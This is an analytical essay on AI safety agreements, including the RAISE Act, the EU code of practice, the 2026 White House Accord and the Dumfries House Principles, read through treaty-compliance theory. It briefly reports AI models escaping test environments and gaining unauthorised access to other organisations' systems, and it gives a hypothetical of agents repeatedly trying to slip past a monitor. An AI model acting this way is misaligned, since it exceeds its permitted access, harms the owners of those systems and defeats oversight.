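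New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to follow California's law closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. A developer can meet both deadlines by reporting within 72 hours, so the two states could agree on much of the text without agreeing on a deadline.

Illinois House Bill 3506, introduced in 2025, would require developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own safety protocols. Such an audit can show that a company broke its protocols, but not whether those protocols were good enough. To judge that, auditors need outside criteria. If the law doesn't supply them, auditors will probably turn to published standards, which could then gain considerable influence without any legislature having chosen them.

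### When "acceptable" starts to bind

From 2 December 2027, European authorities will have to decide what "acceptable" means in particular cases. Suppose that by then the Commission has cited the risk-management standard in its present form. A provider of hiring software has followed every step, including setting its own criteria and recording its evidence, and has concluded that wrongly rejecting one in 40 older applicants is acceptable. A national authority thinks this is far too many. The provider argues that it should be presumed to comply with the law because it conformed to a harmonised standard. The authority replies that the presumption covers the soundness of the process but not the number of wrongful rejections, because the standard's drafters refused to set a limit.

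Both positions are arguable. If the provider is right, the law protects a company's own view of how much discrimination is tolerable, but if the authority is right, the presumption carries little weight on the question that matters most to the applicant. The authority or a court will have to choose and, unlike the members of a committee, give its reasons, which may well differ between countries.

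Providers that sell across Europe would then want a single number, if only to know what is required of them, and rights organisations would want a strict one. Both would ask the committee that avoided the question in 2026 to settle it. By then its members would know which companies each number would shut out of the market, so they would probably find it harder to agree than they would have at the start.

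## When parties keep a rule they support for different reasons

An agreement between the United States and China, or a voluntary standard, lasts only as long as the parties choose to keep it. Nobody can fine either country for ignoring the agreement, and a company can usually drop a voluntary standard without a penalty, whereas a European authority will be able to fine a company that breaks the AI Act. Whether a party keeps a rule it is free to drop depends a good deal on what it would gain by breaking the rule while everyone else kept it.

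### Rules that need policing and rules that don't

In *Coordination and collaboration* (1982), the political scientist Arthur Stein distinguished two kinds of agreement between states. Some settle a coordination game, such as the choice between two file formats, and nobody gains by leaving them. In others, such as a limit on fishing in shared waters, each state would do best by breaking the rule while the others kept it. Stein called solving this second problem collaboration, and thought it required ways to spot cheats and make them comply.

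Stein called a rule self-enforcing only if breaking it immediately harms whoever breaks it, without anyone else having to respond. A driver who runs a red light may hit a lorry whether or not the police are watching. A fishing crew that exceeds its quota comes home with more fish, and suffers for it only if somebody notices and reacts. Stein didn't think either kind of agreement needed a shared principle, and gave OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, as an example of a regime without one.

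Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, warned scholars against treating every problem of cooperation as a problem of cheating. The type of problem affects, for example, whether extra members help. If a twentieth country adopts a data format, the other nineteen have more reason to keep using that format, but if it accepts a limit on training runs, they have one more country to check for cheating.

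AI rules can be sorted by asking what happens to a party that breaks the rule alone.

| Rule | What happens to a party that breaks it alone | Kind of problem |
|---|---|---|
| Shared definitions of AI terms | Others misunderstand its documents | Coordination |
| Common format for test results | Nobody can compare its results with theirs | Coordination |
| Duty to report serious incidents | It avoids embarrassment and perhaps lawsuits | Cheating |
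| Testing before release | Its model reaches customers sooner | Cheating |
| Limit on the size of training runs | It may end up with the most capable model | Cheating, for a larger prize |

Many documents combine both kinds of rule. A government can fill in a shared incident form correctly every time and still leave out its worst incident. Widespread use of the form would show that the format is convenient, but not that governments report honestly.

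The sorting also depends on why a party supports the rule, since a developer that fears hurting people has little wish to skip its tests, even in secret. Stein discusses situations in which only some parties are tempted to break the rule, so the agreement has to restrain those parties and reassure the rest. This is difficult to arrange because few parties will admit that they are tempted.

### How much the future has to matter

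A rule against something tempting can survive without a court to enforce it if the parties expect to deal with each other for a long time. Suppose two developers agree to hold back each new model until outside testers have finished with it. In every round of releases, each gets 3 if both comply and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, each developer does better by cheating whatever the other does, which makes this a prisoners' dilemma.

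Now suppose the rounds continue with no known end, and each developer complies until the other cheats, then never complies again. Let w be the weight a developer gives to the next round's payoff compared with this round's. If w is 0.9, a payoff of 10 next round is worth 9 now. The weight is lower if the developer is impatient or doubts there will be a next round.

Complying in every round is worth 3 + 3w + 3w^2 and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − w). Cheating brings 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + w/(1 − w). Complying is at least as good as cheating when

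w ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

This condition is much harder to meet when cheating is difficult to detect. If the other developer notices only after four rounds, the cheat collects 5 four times before its payoff drops to 1. The condition becomes w^4 ≥ 0.5, so w has to be at least about 0.84. With a delay of twenty rounds, w has to be at least about 0.97. Quicker detection can therefore save an agreement even if the punishment stays the same.

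Parties with different reasons for a rule will often have different payoffs, and so need different weights to comply. Suppose one developer also cares about public safety and values mutual compliance at 4, so it needs a weight of only 0.25. If the other could win an enormous contract by releasing early, and values cheating at 9, it needs a weight of 0.75. Each party has to meet its own condition, so the first developer's concern for safety does not lower the weight the second needs.

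The model leaves out a lot. Its players never mistake an accident for cheating, whereas a real developer might punish a rival for an honest error and wreck the agreement. Its victims always punish cheating, even though abandoning the agreement hurts them too. Its payoffs never change, and no single round is decisive. Stein doubted that repetition would sustain many agreements between states, because states can disappear and the stakes are often too high for them to risk being exploited. A government that believed one training run could give its rival a permanent lead would probably reason the same way.

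The model also takes the content of the rule as given. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, pointed out that a long future makes an agreement easier to enforce but can make it harder to reach, because each side has more reason to hold out for better terms if it expects to live with them for decades.

### Do good records only show easy promises?

States seem to keep most of their agreements, and Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, thought that fear of punishment was rarely the reason. Officials don't have time to keep reassessing whether a treaty is worth obeying, so they follow the established rule. A colleague who wants to break it has to persuade them. Years of negotiation also help governments work out what they want and refuse terms they couldn't accept. Chayes and Chayes admitted that nobody can prove statistically that states generally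 comply, but offered the claim as a useful working assumption.

On their account, governments rarely break a treaty on purpose. More often they break it because the wording is unclear, they lack the means to do what they promised, or the change takes longer than expected. A state that has promised to cut sulphur dioxide emissions, for example, has to change what power stations and drivers do, which takes laws, inspectors and money. People who accept this account tend to recommend clearer rules, technical help and more openness, and to expect little from sanctions.

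In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued that a good compliance record may only mean that states have promised very little. They imagine a school board member who goes to fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras have lost 75% of their rehearsals, and fifteen in a district that has made no cuts. The orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are useless. She hasn't considered that the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier pieces.

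They measure the depth of an agreement by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A shallow agreement requires little change. In their model, two countries would charge tariffs of 100% without a treaty, and as the treaty gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. Sustaining a 5% cut in tariffs requires the threat of a two-period punishment. Even the threat of permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

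Several famous treaties are shallow by this measure. The first strategic arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, in 1972, froze the number of land-based long-range missile launchers at roughly what the two countries already had or were building. Its successor, SALT II, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. Most of the early cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states had ratified the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that required those cuts.

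The Montreal Protocol also supports Chayes and Chayes's view that a loose agreement might be the start of more serious work. Within three years its members had agreed to phase out the main chemicals completely. But the protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, so its members didn't rely on goodwill alone.

Both sides can cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 an international rule limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but for more than twenty years discharges were often many times the legal limit, because inspectors could rarely catch a ship in mid-ocean. From 1978 governments instead required separate ballast tanks, which inspectors can see in port. Owners complied almost perfectly, even though the tanks were expensive and took up cargo space. Downs and colleagues stress that a port could detain a ship without the right certificate, costing the operator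 about $20,000 a day. Openness and punishment worked together here because governments had chosen a requirement that inspectors could check.

Unclear wording and limited capacity cannot explain every breach. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution was clearly written and gave its members enough time, but some still missed their limits, and those with more capable governments complied no better than the others. But Downs and colleagues can measure an agreement's depth only by guessing what states would have done without it, and they call their own estimates crude. The guess is especially hard with AI companies, because a company may promise to run a safety test it had already planned to run.

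### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention is a useful test of both arguments because complying required much more of some members than of others. According to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, it opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. The convention defines what it bans by purpose. Members may not develop or keep germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification, nor weapons designed to deliver them. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine, but not to put in a bomb.

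This wording spared the drafters from listing organisms, and it covers germs that nobody had created in 1972. It also means that an inspector would have to judge intentions, and the convention provides no inspectors. According to Pandora Report's *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention* (2025), the Soviets feared that the Americans would use inspections to spy, while the Americans feared that a secret Soviet programme would go undetected. A member that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The encyclopaedia entry *Biological Weapons Convention* records only one use of this procedure, by Russia in 2022, over a debunked story about weapons in Ukraine.

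The Biological Weapons Convention required little change from the United States. President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in November 1969, so later American compliance is weak evidence of the treaty's influence. Soviet leaders wanted to keep their programme, and they secretly expanded it instead of complying. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that the new work began in about 1972 and used genetic engineering to create germs better suited to war than natural ones. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes the Soviet programme as by far the largest of its kind. Times Higher Education's *Will plague and pox be the weapons of choice in future?* gives estimates of 25,000 to 60,000 staff at its height.

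The explanations that Chayes and Chayes favour do not fit this breach. The Soviet leaders had not misunderstood the text, and they could have complied by not starting the new programme. But Zilinskas complicates the idea of a state calculating its interests. Soviet biology lagged behind Western biology, and Soviet scientists had their own interest in offering genetic engineering to the military, because this would bring the new techniques into Soviet laboratories.

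President Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted the breach in 1992. If one round of the repeated game lasts a year, twenty years of concealment would require a weight of 0.97 on the next year. Western governments had suspected the programme for much of that time but couldn't prove enough to stop it. Under Vladimir Putin, senior Russian officials went back to saying that the Soviet programme had been purely defensive, a denial that the purpose-based wording makes possible.

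The wording of the Biological Weapons Convention can also cause honest disagreement. In 2001 The New York Times revealed that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. American officials called this defensive research, while some arms control experts thought it broke the convention. Examining the model could not settle the dispute, because its legality depended on why the CIA had built it.

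The Biological Weapons Convention's public ban has held. Pandora Report counts 188 members, and no government now openly claims a right to biological weapons. Even the Soviet leaders hid their programme rather than defend it. The convention has done much less to show whether members comply, and governments are still discussing how to strengthen it. Khotcholava (2026) argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that any new measures must also cover risks that AI makes possible.

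### The Basel capital accord

Outsiders could check the Basel accord of 1988 much more easily, at least on the surface. Bank supervisors from the Group of Ten, a group of rich countries, agreed that international banks should hold capital worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. Capital absorbs a bank's losses before its depositors lose anything. The accord was not a treaty, and the committee that wrote it had no power to enforce it.

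Risk weights made the ratio depend partly on what a bank owned. A loan to a company counted in full, a home mortgage counted at half its value, and a bond from a rich country's government usually counted as zero. A bank with $100 million of each therefore had $150 million of risk-weighted assets and needed $12 million of capital.

The supervisors gave two purposes, making banks sounder and reducing unfair competition between them, but countries differed in how much they cared about each. Congress had pressed American regulators to make banks hold more capital after the Latin American debt crisis of 1982, and American banks wanted their Japanese rivals to face the same requirement. When American and British regulators agreed on a joint standard in January 1987, Japan had to worry about its banks' access to New York and London. The political scientists Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors later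 argued that American politicians had used the accord to shift costs onto foreign banks, especially Japanese ones.

Japan accepted the 8% capital requirement and gained some freedom over what counted towards it. At least half of the capital had to be core capital, mainly shareholders' money and retained profits. National regulators had discretion over parts of the rest, and could let a bank count 45% of its unrealised gains on shares. Japan, whose banks owned a great many shares, allowed them to count these gains, while the United States at first did not allow its banks to do so. Two banks that both reported 8% could therefore have quite different amounts of money to absorb losses.

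The 8% minimum was a success, and more than a hundred countries eventually adopted some version of the accord. A 1999 review for the Basel Committee found that the average ratio of large Group of Ten banks rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. But the average bank was already above the minimum when the accord began, so the rule required little change from many banks. The reviewers also found it hard to separate the accord's effect from pressure from investors.

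The definition of capital became a problem for Japanese banks when Japanese share prices fell by more than 60% between the end of 1989 and August 1992. A bank that lost $10 million of unrealised gains lost $4.5 million of countable capital. If it had been exactly at the 8% minimum, it would have had to raise new capital or cut its company lending by about $56 million. In 1998 the Japanese government let banks count part of the increased value of their land as capital, and let them value shares at the purchase price when the market price was lower. Regulators also let banks count future tax savings that depended on the banks making profits. Many banks kept reporting ratios above the minimum while their real condition got worse.

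Banks in other countries exploited the risk weights. A loan to a very safe company required as much capital as a loan to a risky one, so some banks sold their safest loans and kept the riskier ones.

Basel gives some support to both accounts of compliance. The definition left room for different readings, as Chayes and Chayes would expect, but governments and banks used that room deliberately once a strict reading became expensive, which is closer to the view of Downs and colleagues. Investors and foreign supervisors could see whether a bank reported 8%, so falling below it had consequences even without an international enforcer, but they had much more trouble seeing what made up the figure. A compute threshold could lead to similar manoeuvres, since developers and regulators can disagree about which operations count towards the total.

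### What puts these agreements under strain

Parties with different reasons can behave alike for years, until something happens that weakens one reason and leaves the others intact.

A new government may inherit a rule without wanting what its predecessor wanted from it. Chayes and Chayes note that more than ten years of negotiation on the law of the sea produced a treaty that a new American administration then found unacceptable. In 2001, after more than six years of talks, the Bush administration rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. It argued that the inspections wouldn't catch cheats but would expose American defence research and company secrets. Both administrations rejected agreements that had not yet taken effect, which is easier than stopping work an office already does every day.

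A shift in relative power most threatens an agreement that is only a modus vivendi. The Washington Naval Treaty, in force from 1923, limited Japan to three-fifths of the battleship tonnage allowed to Britain or the United States. Japan was soon building beyond the treaty's limits, and one of its cruisers exceeded its announced size by 20%, according to figures in Downs and colleagues. By 1934 Japan's leaders would no longer accept a smaller navy than the others, and they gave notice that Japan would leave the treaty. A limit on training runs could have the same weakness, because the leading country might support it to preserve its lead and lose interest once its rival caught up.

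A rule can also cost little for years and then cost a great deal in a single case, as Japan discovered when its share prices fell. A developer may willingly accept two weeks of testing before each release while the tests find only small faults. Its reason for accepting them will matter much more when a test finds something that would force it to abandon a model on which it has spent billions. If it joined mainly for access to a market, it will look for the interpretation of the rule that keeps its access at the lowest cost. A developer that joined because it feared causing a disaster has a reason to accept the loss, though its investors may not share that reason.

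An accident can make parties want a stricter rule but also lead them to hide what happened. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, but they had no right to inspect the laboratory, and the argument continued until Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992.

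After a serious AI accident, the parties to the hypothetical 72-hour rule would disagree about what to publish. They would at least argue from the same facts if they had already agreed who may examine the system and how soon. Without that agreement, the developer or its government would control the evidence, as the Soviet authorities did for thirteen years after Sverdlovsk.

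## What AI companies have signed and how far they have complied

AI developers hold most of the evidence about their own systems, so outsiders have to rely largely on what developers choose to publish to judge whether they keep their safety promises. The leading developers have made many of these promises since 2023, but the promises have not grown steadily stricter. The people who signed the latest American one openly disagree about how dangerous AI is.

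### The promises of 2023 to 2025

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight commitments to President Biden. Among other things, they promised to have staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to protect model weights from theft, to develop ways to mark AI-generated content, and to report publicly on what their models could do. AllSides' *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards* (2023) pointed out that some of the commitments called for outside oversight but named nobody to audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

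The scope was also unclear. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limits the companies' promises about particular models to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gives examples of that frontier including GPT-4 and Claude 2. If "current" means July 2023, the promises cover nearly every major model these companies have released since. If the frontier moves, they cover only a model more powerful than all its rivals, and a developer in second place could keep releasing models without the promises requiring it to test any of them.

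The companies intended to keep these promises until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. No such federal law followed, so the promises were still in place after the administration that had asked for them left office. After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked the sixteen companies that had signed by then whether they would keep their promises, and reported the replies in *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Only a handful answered publicly. Inflection AI said its commitments remained, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

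At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each promised to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how the company would handle severe risks, before the next summit in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, and each company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below them. The sixteen included Mistral from France, Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu AI from China, and four more companies joined later. Each company chose its own thresholds, so it could set them high enough that it would never have to stop developing or deploying a model.

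Even the word "deploy" can be read in two ways. Google opened its Gemini 2.5 Pro model to the public in March 2025 and published a first safety document for it about three weeks later. In August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises. Google maintained that it was keeping them. It had described the March version as experimental, but someone worried about what the public might do with the model would still call it a release.

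The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is backed by the AI Act. A company that doesn't sign the code must meet the Act's duties in some other way. The code's safety chapter applies to developers of models with systemic risk, who must assess four kinds of danger: help with biological and similar weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. In most cases they must use outside evaluators. They must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. Each developer still proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk but must justify them to a regulator.

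OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code, though Google warned that the EU's rules might slow down AI in Europe. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and complained that other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Because the code has separate chapters, xAI could show which rules it supported, which a company can't do by signing a single-page document.

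### The Accord's four layers

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is such a page. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with six executives: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk of xAI, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined in 2023, were not among the signatories. The document is subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and according to the text in the Free Press Journal, each company should have four layers of control:

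1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well they are aligned, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop them from hacking or accessing technical systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls are "operating as intended" and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing.
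4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

Some of this wording came from recent incidents. Three of the six companies had just disclosed that their models had reached beyond their test environments, and Anthropic had reported four cases of unauthorised access to other people's systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine. People do not need a theory of AI risk to agree that a company's software should not break into someone else's server. Sunstein expected people with different theories to agree on particular cases like this.

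The Accord is much vaguer about how good the controls have to be. It doesn't specify whose intention counts in "operating as intended", though the natural reading is the company's own. Suppose a developer's monitor is meant to stop 99% of its agents' attempts to leave a test environment, and it does. If the agents make 5,000 attempts in a month, 50 succeed. An auditor could truthfully report that the monitor was operating as intended, but the owners of the 50 systems the agents reached would probably not consider it good enough. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 is similar, because the organisation also sets its own limit.

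The signatories want "the technology" as well as the controls to operate as intended. For a model, this might mean following its developer's instructions, doing what the customer paid for, or sharing human aims. These goals can conflict. An agent that breaks into a rival's database on a customer's orders does what the customer intended but probably not what the developer intended. Because the Accord rules out only *unintended* hacking, a developer can keep training models to attack computers for security tests or for a government.

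Luiza Jarovsky, who writes about AI governance, noted that the pledge doesn't define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" or propose a way to measure them, according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. The board committee has to be "independent", but Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta and can replace its directors. The auditor reports its findings to this committee, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish them or show them to the government.

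*Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, in Homeland Security News Wire, tests the Accord against the legal standard for security agreements between companies and the US government's foreign investment committee. Those agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The writer, a former official who negotiated them for the committee, objects that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" have the four layers, words that a government lawyer would strike out because nobody can prove them false. The word "will" appears only in a promise to meet regularly and establish standards. The writer also considers the Accord less detailed than the 2023 commitments. But the companies add at the end that they "are committed to doing this", which is harder to dismiss as an opinion.

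### What the signatories wanted

Trump wanted the companies to police themselves and saw the Accord mainly as an alternative to new law. He had called warnings about AI "hoaxes" two weeks before the signing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), and he told reporters that the Accord was "morally binding".

Amodei had a very different aim. On 12 September he had called for slower development of new models until safeguards could catch up. He thought the most effective way to achieve this was to regulate every frontier company in the United States, with outside audits and evaluators permanently placed inside the companies. Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him. The Accord included only the outside auditor. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the industry,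 noticed that it didn't mention the pace of development.

Zuckerberg explained his signature in a post that The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces. He called the commitment to controls and audits "a significant positive step" that should make people more confident that each lab's technology "will work as intended". That is a reason to test any product, and it doesn't depend on a fear of losing control of AI.

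Huang argued that predictions of human extinction were "not grounded on science". He opposed a coordinated pause and thought each company was responsible for deploying its own products safely. Yet a few days later, according to Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026), he told the journalist Ezra Klein that the labs would have to shut down if they could not make their models safe.

Parts of the text suit each of them. It opens with the belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is close to Huang's position. The promise to meet and write common standards suits Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which were already planning a standards body together. Trump and Amodei could both accept a sentence near the end: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." Amodei could read it as a first step towards the law he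 wanted, and Trump could read "may" and "over time" as a reason not to hurry.

Critics read the same sentence less favorably. *Incumbent Advantage*, a post in the newsletter AI Central, argues that if Congress copies the four layers into law, six companies will have written the rules and complied with them in advance, while smaller competitors will have to pay for new teams and auditors. This is plausible, but *Incumbent Advantage* also claims that every signatory already had such arrangements. If so, the Accord is a shallow agreement, and its immediate effect on safety is small.

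### Ten principles at Buckingham Palace

The Dumfries House Principles of 4 December 2026 address many more subjects but require even less. King Charles III had gathered AI executives in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, organised the confidential talks that followed. The ten principles call for AI that serves people and the environment, is safe and honest by design, and shares its benefits and burdens fairly. One is that "technical power confers no right to govern". The document also calls on developers to address potential existential risks, which the American text does not mention.

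The principles are more exact than governments have been on one point. They require humans to actually make any decision to kill, to convict, or to deny somebody care or liberty, rather than just sign off on it. This would rule out an officer approving 300 suggested targets in ten minutes, but nobody has the authority to enforce it. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) reports that the aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system" and that the principles cannot resolve every philosophical question about AI. The drafters therefore acknowledged that they were agreeing without a complete theory.

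Reports conflict on whether the companies signed the principles. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* cites the BBC and lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. Freedom Bunker reports that the companies helped draft the principles and agreed to them, but that none formally signed. Royal sources took the companies' role in the drafting and their attendance at the palace as evidence of voluntary support. A company could later claim to be a founder of the principles or say that it had only attended a reception.

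The attendees also gave different reasons. George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with governments, spoke of medicine, economic growth and national security, and added that safety should set the pace of progress. Hassabis warned against building fully autonomous or conscious AI that people might lose control of. The king wanted humanity, "as part of nature", to remain sacred.

The five texts differ most in what happens after a company has agreed to them.

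| Text | Who decides how much risk is too much | Who checks | Consequence of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | The company | Nobody named | None |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | The company | Nobody named | None |
| EU code of practice (2025) | The company, which must justify its criteria | The AI Office and, usually, outside evaluators | Possible fines if the company also breaks the AI Act |
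| White House Accord (2026) | The company | An auditor that the company hires | None in the text |
| Dumfries House Principles (2026) | Nobody | Nobody | None |

### Dates, and a possible enforcer

The Accord had no deadlines when the companies signed it. On 3 December, members of Trump's AI task force met representatives of the signatories and set some, according to CNA (2026).

| Date | What the companies should have done by then | Strength of the promise |
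|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team and hired an external auditor | "Agreed" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a process for putting internal controls in place | "Agreed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Set minimum internal standards for those controls | "Committed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance | "Will aim to" |

The companies are due to hire their auditors a month before they have to set the standards that the auditors will check, perhaps so that the auditors can help write them. It is unclear whether "minimum internal standards" means one shared minimum for all six companies or a separate one for each. Separate minimums would let each company keep its own idea of safety, while a shared one would force them to discuss a question they avoided in September. LaCasse describes the deadlines as binding but reports that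 nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, might act against companies that break their commitments. It can act against companies that deceive consumers, even when the promise was voluntary. Under its long-standing policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choice. In 2014, for example, the FTC charged Snapchat with deceiving its users by promising that their messages would disappear, when recipients had several ways to keep them. Snapchat settled and accepted twenty years of independent monitoring of its privacy practices.

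The FTC opened an investigation into several AI companies in 2026, after a series of incidents involving AI agents. In *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, Brinsa (2026) argues that the companies' own safety documents and incident records could become evidence in that investigation. He gives the example of an Anthropic test in which models were told they had no internet access. They did have access, and three models used it to get into the systems of three organisations.

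The Accord itself would be a weak basis for an FTC case, because the agency would have to show that a company misled people by saying what it believed it should do, or that a control was not operating as the company intended. The December deadlines are more useful because they lead companies to make factual claims. If a company announces that it has hired an independent auditor, but the auditor had no access to its models, the FTC can compare the announcement with what happened. The FTC still usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, and it would have to show that the deception mattered to customers.

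Political independence is another difficulty. Lina Khan, who led the FTC under Biden, advised people to take reports of the investigation "with a huge grain of salt" because the agency's current chair had said that the president decides what it does (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). That chair, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the White House task force. He has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that act as a "moat" against competitors (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). An official with that worry might enforce a safety promise because companies should be honest with customers, while doubting that the promise was a good idea.

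### How researchers grade the promises

Researchers have assessed how well companies kept their earlier promises, but nobody can assess compliance with the Accord until its first deadline. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) used a rubric based on the eight commitments of 2023 to score companies on what they had publicly disclosed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted the safety frameworks that companies published after Seoul. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Lily Stelling and colleagues (2025) assessed their contents using risk-management principles from safety-critical industries.

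Two broader indexes assess AI companies without being tied to any single agreement. For one, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group worried about extreme risks from AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies on their safety practices. Academic researchers run the other, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much developers disclose about their models.

| Assessment | What it covered | Result |
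|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | 16 companies and the White House commitments | Highest score 83% (OpenAI), average just over half |
| METR, March 2025 | 20 companies that had joined the Seoul commitments | 12 had published a framework |
| Stelling and colleagues, 2025 | 12 frameworks, scored on 65 criteria | From 8% to 35% |
| Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | Eight companies, graded on 35 indicators | Anthropic and OpenAI C+, Google DeepMind C, xAI and Meta D |
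| Foundation Model Transparency Index, December 2025 | Public disclosure by major developers | Average fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year |

The results after Seoul resemble the history of oil tankers. Anyone can see whether a company has published a framework, and most of the companies have. It is harder to judge whether the framework would stop a dangerous model, and none of the twelve scored much more than a third. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company could reach 52% by adopting the best practices already in the others' frameworks, so the low scores are not due only to criteria that no developer can meet.

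Scores based on disclosure may understate compliance. Companies did worst on the White House commitment to protect model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Some may have had good security but withheld the details to avoid helping thieves. Still, a customer or a government can't rely on a safeguard that nobody outside the company has seen. An auditor with access to confidential information could help if someone published the auditor's conclusions.

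Some of the transparency index's questions and companies changed between editions, so its fall doesn't mean that every company became more secretive. The Future of Life Institute's grades partly depend on how seriously its panel takes extreme risks. No company got higher than a D for its plans to keep control of AI at least as capable as people. Someone who shared Huang's view of those risks would give this category much less weight and might rank the companies differently.

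These grades can't show whether a promise caused the behaviour. FedScoop found some evidence that the 2023 commitments had pushed companies to report on their progress. Google published updates, and Salesforce described changes that made one of its features produce less toxic text. But FedScoop warned that the companies might have done the same work without a White House pledge. They had commercial reasons to test their models for embarrassing faults, and several had safety teams before they signed anything.

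The scores do show that companies with very different records can sign the same agreement, so we can learn little about a company from its signature. Meta rejected the EU code, xAI accepted one chapter of it, and both had a D from the Future of Life Institute when they signed the Accord alongside Anthropic and OpenAI. All six companies then had the same deadlines.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

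Anthropic, which received the highest grade in that index, withdrew one of the industry's best-known promises two months later. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, the company had promised to pause training more powerful models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place first. The policy became a model for the frameworks that companies promised in Seoul. It also led Anthropic to apply stricter protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because the company could not rule out that the model would help somebody make a dangerous weapon.

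A new version of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026 without the promise to pause even if competitors did not. Anthropic would now consider holding back mainly if it had a significant lead over them. The company separated its own plans from what it thought the whole industry should do, and promised regular public reports on the risks of its models. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

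This fits the previous section's account of cheating quite well. A developer that pauses while its rival continues gets the worst payoff in the game, and Anthropic had promised to accept that payoff without asking anything of the others. The promise was easy to keep while its models were far from the danger threshold, but as they approached it, the company had to consider what keeping the promise would involve.

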